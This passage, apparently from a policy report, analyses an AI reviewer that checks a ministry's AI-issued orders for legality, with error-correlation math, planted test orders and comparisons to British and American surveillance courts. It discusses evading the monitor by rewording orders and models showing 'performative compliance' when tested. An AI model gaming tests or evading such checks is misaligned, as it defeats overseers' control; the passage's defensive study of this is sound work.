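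This rule works only if the reviewer's estimates are calibrated, so that about one in twenty of the orders it rates at 5 per cent are unlawful. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cites work by Jiang and colleagues showing that AI judges are poorly calibrated on items about which people disagree. Contested legal questions are such items, so the estimates are likely to be least reliable for the orders on which the designer most needs them.

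### Predicting a court or applying the text

The reviewer could try to predict what a court would hold, or it could read the statute and decide for itself. A prediction is easier to test, because a later judgment can show that it was wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues call judgment prediction a crucial task for law-following AI. But according to the workshop proceedings, legal systems also need explanations, and judges often deliberately omit parts of their reasoning from their opinions, which makes those opinions less useful as data.

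Davidson assumes that the judges act in good faith. The reviewer should also assume that the court hears the case with the full file. Without that second assumption, the reviewer might approve the freeze simply because no legislator could get a hearing before the vote.

A reviewer that applies the text of the law can assess orders that no court has seen, but it needs a way to interpret that text. One of the two legislators might have given money to a march that later turned violent. A textualist, who goes by the ordinary meaning of the words, might say that this connects her account with organised violence. A purposivist, who asks what the legislature was trying to achieve, might say that the statute was meant for people who finance armed groups. Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an AI following the letter of the law can satisfy its wording while defeating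 its purpose, and that an AI following the spirit needs the contestable moral and social judgment that law-following was supposed to avoid.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI models disagree when applying the same rule. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models, a list of principles in ordinary language. Five other models then judged whether replies in a sample of 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For the rules on equal treatment and on acting solely for humanity's benefit, the figure exceeded 85 per cent.

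The researchers next tested twelve methods of telling the models how to interpret the five most disputed rules, using 5,000 conversations. The methods came from legal practice and included a narrow reading and a broad one. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, *D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*), where *P*(*y*) is the share of models that give answer *y*. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. Disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models received no method, although for some rules only a few methods reduced it.

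Without instructions, all five models tended towards broad readings. In the case of the frozen accounts, reading the emergency power broadly would help the minister, but doing the same with immunity would help the legislators. The reviewer's instructions should therefore name a method of interpretation, and the ministry should have no say in choosing it. Consistent readings can still be inaccurate, since five models that all read the emergency statute too broadly would have an entropy of zero.

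### How well models judge legality

LegalBench, the best-known test of legal AI, is a collection of mostly short tasks, such as classifying a contract clause or deciding whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. On 13 October, Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56 per cent, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51 and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30. AI grades on law exams have also risen, according to O'Keefe and colleagues, from no better than a B for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to several A+ grades for OpenAI's o3 in spring 2025.

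A score near 89 per cent would be poor for a reviewer of routine orders. If the reviewer wrongly refused 11.44 per cent of the ministry's lawful orders, it would stop more than 1,100 a day. The comparison is crude because most permit renewals are easier than a LegalBench task, but a reviewer with a good benchmark score could still wrongly refuse too many lawful orders to be workable.

The Colombian study by Manrique and colleagues is closer to a ministry's work because it covers constitutional and administrative law. Law students and a legal team wrote 1,042 questions, which specialists then reviewed. Fifteen models answered from memory, without internet access. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 per cent and the worst 57.7 per cent. The models did worst in administrative and procedural law, averaging about 71 per cent in each.

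The models did much worse when they had to write an answer. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score for correctness, 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines an answer's factual overlap with an expert's reference answer and their similarity in meaning, so it is not the percentage of answers that were right. Longer answers also tended to score higher. Still, models whose answers stuck more closely to the question tended to score lower for correctness, so an official who chose a reviewer by how well it seemed to respond could choose a bad one.

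Access to current law would probably improve these results, as Manrique and colleagues suggest, and developers have since released newer models. But the study cites earlier research in which commercial legal tools that retrieved sources still answered 17 to 33 per cent of questions incorrectly.

It is less clear whether a ministry could change a ruling by rewording the order, and no one seems to have tested this directly with legal orders. In a test outside law, Kohli asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, rising to 72.5 per cent with reworded instructions and 72.9 per cent with the answer options in reverse order. These totals are stable, but many individual answers could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

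A minister could keep rewording an unlawful order until the reviewer approved it. If the reviewer missed an unlawful order 10 per cent of the time and each attempt were independent (both invented assumptions), the chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 per cent. Real attempts would be less independent, but the reviewer should still be able to consult the hub's log of earlier declarations.

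### From exam scores to constitutional questions

Unlike an exam question, the question of whether an emergency power covers a sitting legislator's bank account may come without all the facts or an agreed answer. The ministry chooses which facts go into the file, and competent constitutional lawyers may disagree about the answer until a court decides. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a benchmark's value depends on how well its inputs match real cases, how subjective its answers are, how well it holds up over time, and whether its questions have leaked into training data. Legal tests also depend on the jurisdiction, so a high score on American tasks is little evidence that a system can interpret another country's constitution.

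AI reviewers are particularly weak on new law. Manrique and colleagues asked fifteen models a question about a 2024 ruling of Colombia's Constitutional Court on job protection, and only one answered correctly. The researchers think the ruling was too recent to be in the models' training data. A reviewer would have the same difficulty with an emergency decree issued days earlier unless it was given the text, and even then there would be no judgments showing how courts apply the decree.

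Some evidence, however, favors AI reviewers. Manrique and colleagues describe a blind study in which sixteen American law professors preferred AI models' short answers to legal questions over those of their peers. AI may also be better than expected at applying vague standards such as "reasonable grounds". O'Keefe and colleagues report that models judging whether someone was negligent reasoned much as jurors do, giving more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. Most scholars think cost and effectiveness should count for more, so the models may have reproduced a human bias along with human judgment.

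Test scores are more useful for choosing between candidate reviewers than for estimating how often the chosen one will make mistakes. In the Colombian study, the models' ranking on multiple-choice questions closely matched their ranking on written answers, with a correlation of 0.94, even though they scored far lower on the written answers. The safest ruling an AI reviewer can give on a new constitutional question is usually to refer it to a higher authority.

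### Tests with unlawful orders

The tests closest to the reviewer's task come from military law. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models unlawful targeting orders and measured legal alignment by their refusals. The paper found almost no other published work that explicitly tested language models against the law of armed conflict. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) has since added 519 prompts based on sources including the law of war and the rules of engagement, and measures both accuracy and refusal.

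Counting only refusals would be misleading, because a model that refused every order would score perfectly. A test for a reviewer also needs lawful orders that closely resemble the unlawful ones. Military tests draw on written doctrine about particular acts, such as attacking civilians, whereas civilian abuses often use a real power for a forbidden purpose, as in the ministry's freeze. No published benchmark seems to cover unlawful orders from a civilian government.

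### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Even a mediocre reviewer is useful if it catches what the serving AI misses. Software engineers hoped for the same benefit from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three programs fails in one of every 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, two or more fail together in only about three cases in a million.

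In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs without communicating. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After the programs had passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran each one on a million random cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same case far more often than chance would explain, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson published a reply accusing them of making inaccurate statements about it.

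Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that a few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, accounted for most of the joint failures. The students had worked alone, without copying from one another, but some cases were harder than others and they made mistakes on the same ones.

The same thing could happen with orders. Ten unlawful orders might arrive each day, eight obvious and two difficult. If each AI always catches the obvious ones and misses a difficult one half the time, each misses one order a day on average. Even if their mistakes on any particular order are independent, both miss a difficult order a quarter of the time, so an average of 0.5 unlawful orders a day get past both. Someone who knew only that each AI missed 10 per cent of unlawful orders, and assumed independence, would have expected 0.1.

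Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the initial trial. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, even across different tools and languages. Other joint failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, and an ambiguous statute might mislead two legal AIs in the same way.

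Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million cases. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes made by only one program in a group, but not those shared by two or more.

### How often language models share mistakes

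Kohli's experiment gives a direct estimate for AI judges. The nine models came from seven developers, and human judgments supplied the correct answers, with 100 people labelling each item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

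*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is their average correlation. Nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and two are equivalent to 1.44. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise this number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. On a different task, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

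*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure on a much larger set of models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third expected from random choice. In the Colombian legal test, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

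These last two percentages cannot be used as the correlation in a calculation about approvals. Two AIs that both wrongly approve an order have by definition given the same answer, so the calculation depends on how often both are wrong at once. The percentages do suggest that the models share misconceptions, and if two AIs wrongly approve an order for the same reasons, each approval could seem to confirm the other. Part of the overlap may also come from faulty tests, since *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that some wrong answers on which models agreed came from flawed questions.

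Much of this research judges models by majority vote, but a reviewer with a veto can stop an order alone. In the Colombian study, a vote of all fifteen models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model, yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. If any one model could stop an order, few unlawful orders would pass all fifteen, but any model's false refusal would also stop a lawful order.

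### The cost of shared error for the ministry

The following rates are invented to show how the calculation works. Of the 10,000 daily orders, 10 are unlawful. The serving AI and the reviewer each miss 10 per cent of the unlawful orders and wrongly refuse 1 per cent of the lawful ones. Either may refuse, so an unlawful order goes ahead only if both miss it. With a miss rate *p* and an error correlation *ρ*, the probability of that is:

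*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If the errors are independent, *ρ* is 0 and the probability is 0.1² = 0.01, so 0.1 unlawful orders a day get through, or one every ten days. If *ρ* is 0.5, the probability is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, so 0.55 a day get through, or about one every two days.

Shared error has the opposite effect on lawful orders, because fewer are stopped in total when the two AIs wrongly refuse the same ones. If each AI wrongly refuses a lawful order with probability *q*, the probability that at least one of them stops it is 2*q* − [*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)]. Of the 9,990 lawful orders each day, about 199 are stopped when the errors are independent and 149 when *ρ* is 0.5. The table also includes the two correlations measured on text-grading tasks, which may differ from the correlation on real orders.

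| Arrangement | Unlawful orders let through per day | Lawful orders stopped per day |
|---|---|---|
| Serving AI alone | 1.00 | 100 |
| With reviewer, *ρ* = 0 | 0.10 | 199 |
| With reviewer, *ρ* = 0.206 | 0.29 | 178 |
| With reviewer, *ρ* = 0.391 | 0.45 | 160 |
| With reviewer, *ρ* = 0.5 | 0.55 | 149 |
| With reviewer, *ρ* = 1 | 1.00 | 100 |

If *ρ* is the same for both kinds of error, it does not change how many extra lawful orders the reviewer stops for each extra unlawful order it catches. An independent reviewer catches 0.9 more of the ministry's unlawful orders a day and stops 99 more lawful ones. A reviewer with *ρ* at 0.5 catches 0.45 more and stops 49 more. The ratio is about 110 to 1 in both cases. Few extra refusals are therefore not a sign of precision, because correlation also reduces the protection the reviewer adds.

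Most refusals would be mistakes in any of these cases, because unlawful orders are rare. If the two AIs' errors were independent, they would stop about 209 orders a day, only 10 of them unlawful. Whoever handles the refusals would soon learn to assume that a refusal was a mistake, which is one more reason to keep the list of orders that need a ruling short.

The calculation also assumes that unlawful orders arrive at random. A minister who controls the serving AI can try different versions of an order in private until that AI approves one. The chance that the reviewer also misses it is then *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*), which is 10 per cent with independent errors and 55 per cent when *ρ* is 0.5. It could be higher still for an order written to exploit a weakness that both AIs share.

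### Reducing shared error

Buying the reviewer from a different developer should make it less likely to share the first system's errors, but the measured benefit varies. In Kohli's main test, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the most correlated pair, a Claude model and a Gemini model, came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2.2 on another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a larger difference of 0.19 in error correlation between same-family and cross-family pairs on one dataset. A separate developer is still worth having, partly because a developer that supplied both systems could control both.

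Choosing the most capable models can make the reviewer's errors overlap more with those of the AI it reviews. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. They also found that an AI judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted mistakes that it shared with them. A weaker reviewer would miss more unlawful orders by itself, so the designer should compare candidates by how many unlawful orders get past both AIs and how many lawful ones they stop.

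Two models that learned a country's law from the same statutes, textbooks and websites may misunderstand it in the same way. Training the reviewer on different data might help, although nobody seems to have tested this for legal review. A developer could train it further on judgments, parliamentary debates and expert opinions that the serving AI has not seen. The reviewer could also search an official legal database while it works, so that it does not rely on an outdated rule from its training.

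Attestations from outside the ministry also reduce errors shared by both AIs. If both rely on a file from which the ministry has removed an exculpatory bank record, they will make the same mistake even if their legal reasoning is completely independent.

Having the reviewer use a different method from the serving AI is the most promising change, but also the least proven. The serving AI might predict the court's ruling while the reviewer applies the statute, or the reviewer might build the best case against each order. An argument graph could require the reviewer to establish every legal condition separately. He and colleagues showed that changing the interpretive method can change a model's judgment, but not that it makes errors less correlated. Asking the models to reason step by step is not enough, since in Kohli's test it raised the average error correlation from 0.391 to 0.456.

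Some errors that both AIs make have to be fixed by changing the law. Luxi He and colleagues propose rewriting an ambiguous rule until different interpretive methods lead to the same result, as an agency might clarify a vague statute through regulations. If both AIs keep misreading the emergency power, the legislature could state whether that power covers sitting members. The ministry should not write the clarification, since it would then be defining its own powers.

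### Testing the reviewer with planted orders

Measuring how often unlawful orders get through by auditing real ones would take too long. With the invented rates and *ρ* at 0.5, an auditor would have to examine about 18,000 approved orders to expect to find one unlawful order. It is quicker to use planted orders, which are fictitious orders whose legality the tester already knows, mixed in with the real ones.

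Lawyers outside the ministry could write the test orders in pairs. One order would be lawful, such as an account freeze under a valid court order, and the other would be identical except for one fact that makes the freeze unlawful. The court order might have expired, or the account holder might have become a legislator. A reviewer that gives the same ruling on both has failed to distinguish them. The lawyers should also write each order in several ways, some with a claim of urgency or a misleading legal memorandum, to test whether the wording changes the ruling.

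The planted orders should pass through the ordinary channel so that both AIs judge them. The gate needs a secret list of these orders so that it can intercept any the AIs approve before the instruction reaches a bank. Neither the AIs nor the ministry should have access to the list. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which a model behaves lawfully when it detects a test and differently afterwards. Invented names or impossible dates could give the test away, so the lawyers should base the planted orders on real ones.

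For every planted order, the tester records which AI missed it. If *a* and *b* are the two miss rates and *j* is the share that both missed, the error correlation is:

*ρ* = (*j* − *ab*) / √[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)]

In a test with 200 planted unlawful orders, each AI might miss 20, including 11 that both miss. The individual miss rates *a* and *b* are then 0.1, the joint miss rate *j* is 0.055, and the correlation *ρ* is 0.5. If the errors were independent, both AIs would miss about two of the same orders. The tester should repeat the calculation for planted lawful orders, since the correlation may differ.

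Even if no order gets past both AIs in 300 attempts, the tester can be only 95 per cent confident that the joint miss rate for such orders is below about 1 per cent. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 planted orders. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software on which lives depend, testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates or prove that separately written programs fail independently at those rates.

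Planted orders also require a known answer, which new constitutional questions don't have. For those, the tester can check whether the reviewer refers the order instead of guessing. The tester can also give the reviewer the facts of real cases that courts decided after its training ended, without the judgments, and compare its predictions with the courts' decisions. The tester should repeat the tests whenever either AI changes, using new orders that neither developer has seen.

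The most demanding test imitates a dishonest minister. Lawyers with access to the serving AI would rewrite unlawful orders until it approved them, then send only the approved versions to the reviewer. The share that the reviewer stops directly measures the protection it adds when the ministry is trying to get around the law.

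## Using an outside legal authority as the reviewer

An AI reviewer that refers difficult orders to a higher authority needs somebody to receive them. For the ministry, that could be a constitutional court, a panel of retired judges or a commissioner whose post the legislature created for this purpose.

No court appears to review a government's orders to its AI, so the nearest evidence comes from surveillance. In Britain and the United States, judges rule on secret government requests before anyone carries them out. As with the freeze order, the government writes the file, the person affected does not know about the hearing, and a mistake can do harm that nobody can fully repair.

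### The British double lock

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs phone tapping, hacking and other covert methods. An intelligence agency that wants to listen to a suspect's calls applies in writing for a warrant, and a minister decides whether to issue it. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve the minister's decision before the warrant takes effect, except in urgent cases. The two decisions are known as the double lock. For some police warrants, a chief constable takes the minister's place.

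The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on whether the warrant is necessary on a ground that the Act allows, such as national security, and whether the conduct it would authorise is proportionate to its aim. The commissioner must apply the same principles as a court in judicial review, in which judges test whether an official decision was lawful, and must take enough care to meet the Act's duties on privacy.

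Judicial review can be a weak test. Under its traditional standard, named after the Wednesbury case, a court overturns a decision only if no reasonable authority could have made it. Computer Weekly reported that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) had rejected this approach. The commissioners instead consider whether a less intrusive measure would have worked, and whether the warrant strikes a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests. They agreed on this guidance among themselves, and IPCO says it does not bind them.

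The standard of review could decide the frozen accounts case. Under the Wednesbury test, a commissioner might approve the freeze because a reasonable minister could have feared violence. A commissioner who considered proportionality might refuse it, because blocking payments to armed groups would address the same danger without taking away the legislators' access to their money. The law that sets up a reviewer should therefore state which test applies.

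A commissioner who refuses a warrant must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the office, to decide. If the Commissioner also refuses, the minister has no further appeal, although the agency can submit a new application with better evidence. The minister therefore gets a second opinion but can't keep asking judges until one agrees.

### British refusals in 2024

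IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 13 refusals by Judicial Commissioners. The table covers the kinds of request for which IPCO published both the number considered and the number refused.

| Request | Considered | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept a target's communications | 3,059 | 1 | 0.03% |
| Hack a target's equipment | 3,036 | 8 | 0.26% |
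| Keep legally privileged material | 144 | 3 | 2.1% |
| Hold a class of bulk personal datasets | 90 | 1 | 1.1% |
| All others | 886 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 7,215 | 13 | 0.18% |

The commissioners refused about one request in 555. They asked for more information much more often, in 93 cases, and in most of those the applicant either supplied it or revised the request so that the commissioner could approve it. Requests to retain confidential exchanges between lawyers and their clients had the highest refusal rate. The commissioners may examine those requests more closely, or the agencies may misjudge them more often, but three refusals are too few to tell which.

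Some scrutiny does not appear in these figures. Shortly before a new regime for less sensitive datasets began in 2024, the intelligence agencies showed draft applications to IPCO, which raised concerns about how the agencies had defined the categories of data. If an agency corrects a draft after such advice and the application is then approved, the statistics show only the approval.

### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

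Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to rule on government requests to spy on suspected foreign agents. The Chief Justice designates its eleven judges from the federal district courts. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the main test. The judge must find probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis in the facts, to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses, or is about to use, the phone line, account or other facility in question. The judge reaches this conclusion herself, whereas a British commissioner reviews a conclusion that a minister has already reached.

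The government must submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants the court to consider it. The court can then ask questions or object, and the government may add facts, narrow its request or give up. If it goes ahead, it files a signed final application. It cannot take a rejected application to another judge of the court, but it can appeal to a three-judge Court of Review and, after that, to the Supreme Court.

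Normally only the government appears before the court. Telling the target would defeat the surveillance, so no one argues on the target's behalf. To reduce this imbalance, the court can appoint an amicus curiae, an outside expert who may argue for privacy and civil liberties or explain a technology. It must appoint one when an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds that inappropriate.

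These appointments are rare, but they can matter. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven in 2024, involving five people, while the court received 352 applications. A January 2025 opinion released by ODNI concerns an FBI application to use a classified surveillance technique that raised new legal questions. The court appointed an amicus and then denied the application because the FBI had not shown probable cause for each place or facility it wanted to monitor. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, by the US privacy organisation EPIC, lists the vetting of immigrants by semi-automated methods, without individual suspicion, among the subjects on which amici have advised.

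An amicus helps most with legal questions. She can argue about what a statute means, but she may be unable to find out that the FBI's informant has changed his story. For the freeze, the designer should appoint an advocate for the forty legislators and let the advocate read the ministry's whole file and question its investigators.

A freeze also differs from a phone tap because the account holders find out as soon as a payment fails, so the authority can hear the ministry alone at first and the legislators soon afterwards. English courts follow this pattern when they freeze assets without warning. The applicant must disclose facts that count against it, and the court then holds a hearing with both sides.

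### The dispute over approval rates

Critics have long called the American court a rubber stamp, usually citing its early decades. Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, reports that the court granted 18,742 warrants and rejected four between 1979 and 2004, and that fewer than 200 requests needed changes before approval, almost all of them in 2003 and 2004. On those figures, the court seldom required changes before 2003.

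Defenders reply that most of the scrutiny happens before the final application, and the latest figures partly support them. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that the government filed 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2025, of which 250 sought electronic surveillance. The court approved at least some surveillance in all 250 and modified the proposed orders in only eight.

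The same letter gives the courts' own count, which includes the outcomes of proposed applications. Of 257 proposals, the court granted 157 unchanged, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely, so it changed or rejected 39 per cent. The equivalent figure for 2024, calculated from the courts' report for that year, was 26 per cent.

The Administrative Office counts an application as denied if the government drops it after learning that the court would not grant it, which is a sensible way to capture hidden refusals. But the count of 82 modifications does not show how much protection they gave, because a "modified" order might protect someone from surveillance altogether or only require the FBI to report back to the court. The category also leaves out cases in which the judge's questions led the government to add facts to its application without changing the proposed order.

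The approval rate cannot settle the argument because it depends on what the government files as well as on what the judge does. Suppose two governments each submit 1,000 requests. The first has careful lawyers, who let only two unlawful requests through, and its judge refuses both. The second submits 50 unlawful requests among its 1,000, and its judge refuses only two. Both judges approve 99.8 per cent of requests, even though the second approved 48 unlawful ones and the first approved none.

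To tell these cases apart, someone would have to estimate how many approved requests were unlawful. Experienced lawyers could re-examine a random sample of requests using all the government's evidence, without knowing how the judge had ruled. If the court's leadership agreed, the overseer could also submit fictitious requests with known defects, as in the tests of an AI reviewer. If the court assigned cases at random, large differences between its judges' refusal rates would suggest that the outcome depended too much on which judge heard the case.

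Testing the defenders' claim about care before filing requires separate data. The Justice Department could publish how many requests its lawyers rejected or sent back to the FBI, and why. The court could keep each draft with a note of who asked for a change and whether it altered the target, the method or only the wording. The statistics that Congress requires include none of this. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* lists the required contents, mainly totals of applications and outcomes and details of amicus appointments.

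Public evidence shows that the court changes or rejects 39 per cent of proposals, which disproves the strongest version of the charge that it is a rubber stamp. The evidence does not show how often the court approves requests it should refuse. A designer who wants to measure this for a new reviewer should collect drafts and audit samples from the first day, because they are hard to reconstruct later.

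### The Carter Page applications

A judge can test the reasoning in an application but usually cannot see what the government left out. The best-known example is the surveillance of Carter Page, a former foreign policy adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. The court approved an initial application in October 2016 and three renewals in 2017, with a different judge signing each of the four orders.

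In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's Inspector General, reported 17 significant errors and omissions across the four applications. The FBI had not told the court that another US agency had earlier approved Page as a contact, or that he had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. It had relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, and kept relying on them after Steele's main source gave the FBI a conflicting account. An FBI lawyer had altered an email to state that Page had not been a source for the other agency. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

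Horowitz found no evidence that the agents who prepared the applications had meant to mislead the court, but found their explanations unsatisfactory. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two applications had not established probable cause.

The FBI already had a safeguard against such errors. Under rules from 2001 known as the Woods Procedures, agents had to keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement in an application. Horowitz's office checked how well this worked in 29 other applications to monitor Americans. By March 2020 it had found that the FBI could not locate the file for four of them, and that the other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements. The full audit, published in September 2021, found more than 400 failures to follow the procedures in those 29 applications. It also found that about 180 of the required files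 were missing, destroyed or incomplete, among more than 7,000 applications from roughly five years.

The Justice Department judged only a few of the errors material and maintained that they had not invalidated the surveillance orders. That may well be right, because many of the 400 failures were missing documents for statements that could still have been true. But the audit also shows that the judges had been relying on a check the FBI often failed to carry out.

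Even a perfect Woods file would not have prevented the worst errors in the Page case. The file shows whether a document supports each sentence in the application. If the agent leaves out a fact that helps the target, there is no sentence to check. An AI reviewer that traced every claim in the ministry's file back to a source would miss omissions of this kind too.

A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Let *h* be the share of unlawful orders whose defect does not appear in the file, and *p* the share of the remaining unlawful orders that the reviewer misses. The total share missed is:

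*h* + (1 − *h*)*p*

If *h* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.1 (both invented), the reviewer misses 55 per cent of unlawful orders. A tenfold improvement in its legal reasoning, to a *p* of 0.01, cuts this only to 50.5 per cent. Halving *h*, the share of incomplete files, with *p* still at 0.1, cuts it to 32.5 per cent. Once a reviewer is reasonably competent, better access to facts may therefore prevent more missed orders than better judgment would.

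### Reforms since the audit

Congress changed the court's procedure in April 2024 through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. According to ODNI, every application must now include a certification that it is accurate and complete, and any potentially exculpatory information the applicant knows about and has not already covered. An application for electronic surveillance or a physical search cannot rely on press reports or material from political sources unless it identifies the source and corroborates the information.

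Under other changes, the judge who approved surveillance of an American must generally handle any renewal. The renewal application must summarise the intelligence the earlier surveillance produced, so the judge can see whether it supports the original suspicion. The court must also appoint lawyers to help judges examine surveillance applications. A government employee who commits intentional misconduct before the court faces mandatory discipline, which can mean suspension without pay or dismissal.

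These rules would have made the Page applications riskier to file, and a single judge would have had a better chance of noticing that the later ones added little. Their main weakness is that applicants have to disclose only what they know. An agent who has not looked in another agency's records can honestly certify an incomplete application, and the court's own lawyers start with the same papers. ODNI's annual figures cover matters such as orders, targets and database searches but not factual errors in applications, so they cannot show whether accuracy has improved.

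A ministry could copy most of these rules. The official responsible for the freeze would sign a statement that the file included everything known in the legislators' favour, and the same judge would hear any request for an extension. The duty to disclose should be broader than the American one and also cover anything in the legislators' favour that a reasonable search of the government's records would have found.

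### False and missing information in Britain

Britain's double lock depends on the agencies' honesty in the same way. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises an inquiry into the domestic security service, MI5, and one of its informants. MI5's policy is to neither confirm nor deny who works for it. An MI5 officer departed from that policy when dealing with a BBC journalist and did not report it. MI5 then falsely told courts that it had kept to the policy throughout, and twice gave IPCO the same assurance.

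Other people in MI5 knew the truth, and the informant's file contained evidence that should have prompted further inquiry. Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, said that such failings of candour "undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability." The case concerned evidence in litigation and answers to an inspectorate, not a warrant application, but it is relevant to warrants because commissioners depend on the same agencies for their facts.

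Sometimes an institution openly withholds information instead. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give the commissioner certain documents, the first time any public authority had done so. The commissioner challenged the decision and obtained the documents in September 2024. A dispute of that length would make a reviewer useless for an urgent order. The law should allow the reviewer to refuse any order for which the institution has withheld a document.

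British and American reviewers also check what happened after their approvals. IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024 and is building a system that lets commissioners mark particular warrants for inspection. A similar system would suit the ministry's reviewer. A judge who approved the freeze of two accounts but doubted one witness could ask an inspector to interview that witness the following week.

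### Orders that an AI prepares

IPCO's staffing suggests roughly how many orders judges could handle. Since October 2024 it has had 13 Judicial Commissioners who each work 80 days a year, or 1,040 working days in total. At the 2024 caseload, that is about seven requests per commissioner per working day, even if they do nothing else. At that rate, the same staff could rule on about 20 of the ministry's 10,000 daily orders, or one in 500. If the ministry sent 500 orders a day, it would need more than 300 part-time commissioners.

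Britain handles larger volumes by letting people other than judges rule on less intrusive requests. Public authorities reported more than 345,000 authorisations in 2024 for communications data, which shows who contacted whom and when but not what they said. Trained staff at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) rule on many of these requests, while judges concentrate on the more serious powers. In a ministry, an AI reviewer could do the work of those staff and pass the hardest orders to a judge. IPCO is looking for ways to use AI in its own work, but it intends to keep a human involved and will not let AI tools make its decisions.

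An AI could also make the applications look better without making the orders more lawful. IPCO's inspectors criticised one application from the prison service for failing to describe the surveillance equipment or where it would be placed. An AI would be unlikely to leave such a gap, so a judge could no longer treat sloppy drafting as a warning. An AI that had read thousands of past rulings could also learn which facts and phrases lead to approval. The refusal rate might then fall even further for reasons unrelated to the care that the court's defenders describe.

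Complete logs are the main advantage of AI-prepared requests. An agent compiling an application by hand leaves few traces of the documents he read but left out. A serving AI can record every search, every document it opened and every draft. If it found a bank record that cleared a legislator and then left that record out of the application, the log would show both steps. In the Page case, such a log might have revealed that the FBI had received the contradictory account from Steele's source before it applied for the later renewals.

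The log covers only what passes through the system. A minister can explain his real purpose to an aide in a corridor, and officials can keep an awkward document out of the database. The AI's written reasoning may also leave out part of how it reached its answer, so the reviewer should give more weight to the records of its searches and actions. As with the hub's log, the reviewer should receive its own copy of those records as the system creates them.

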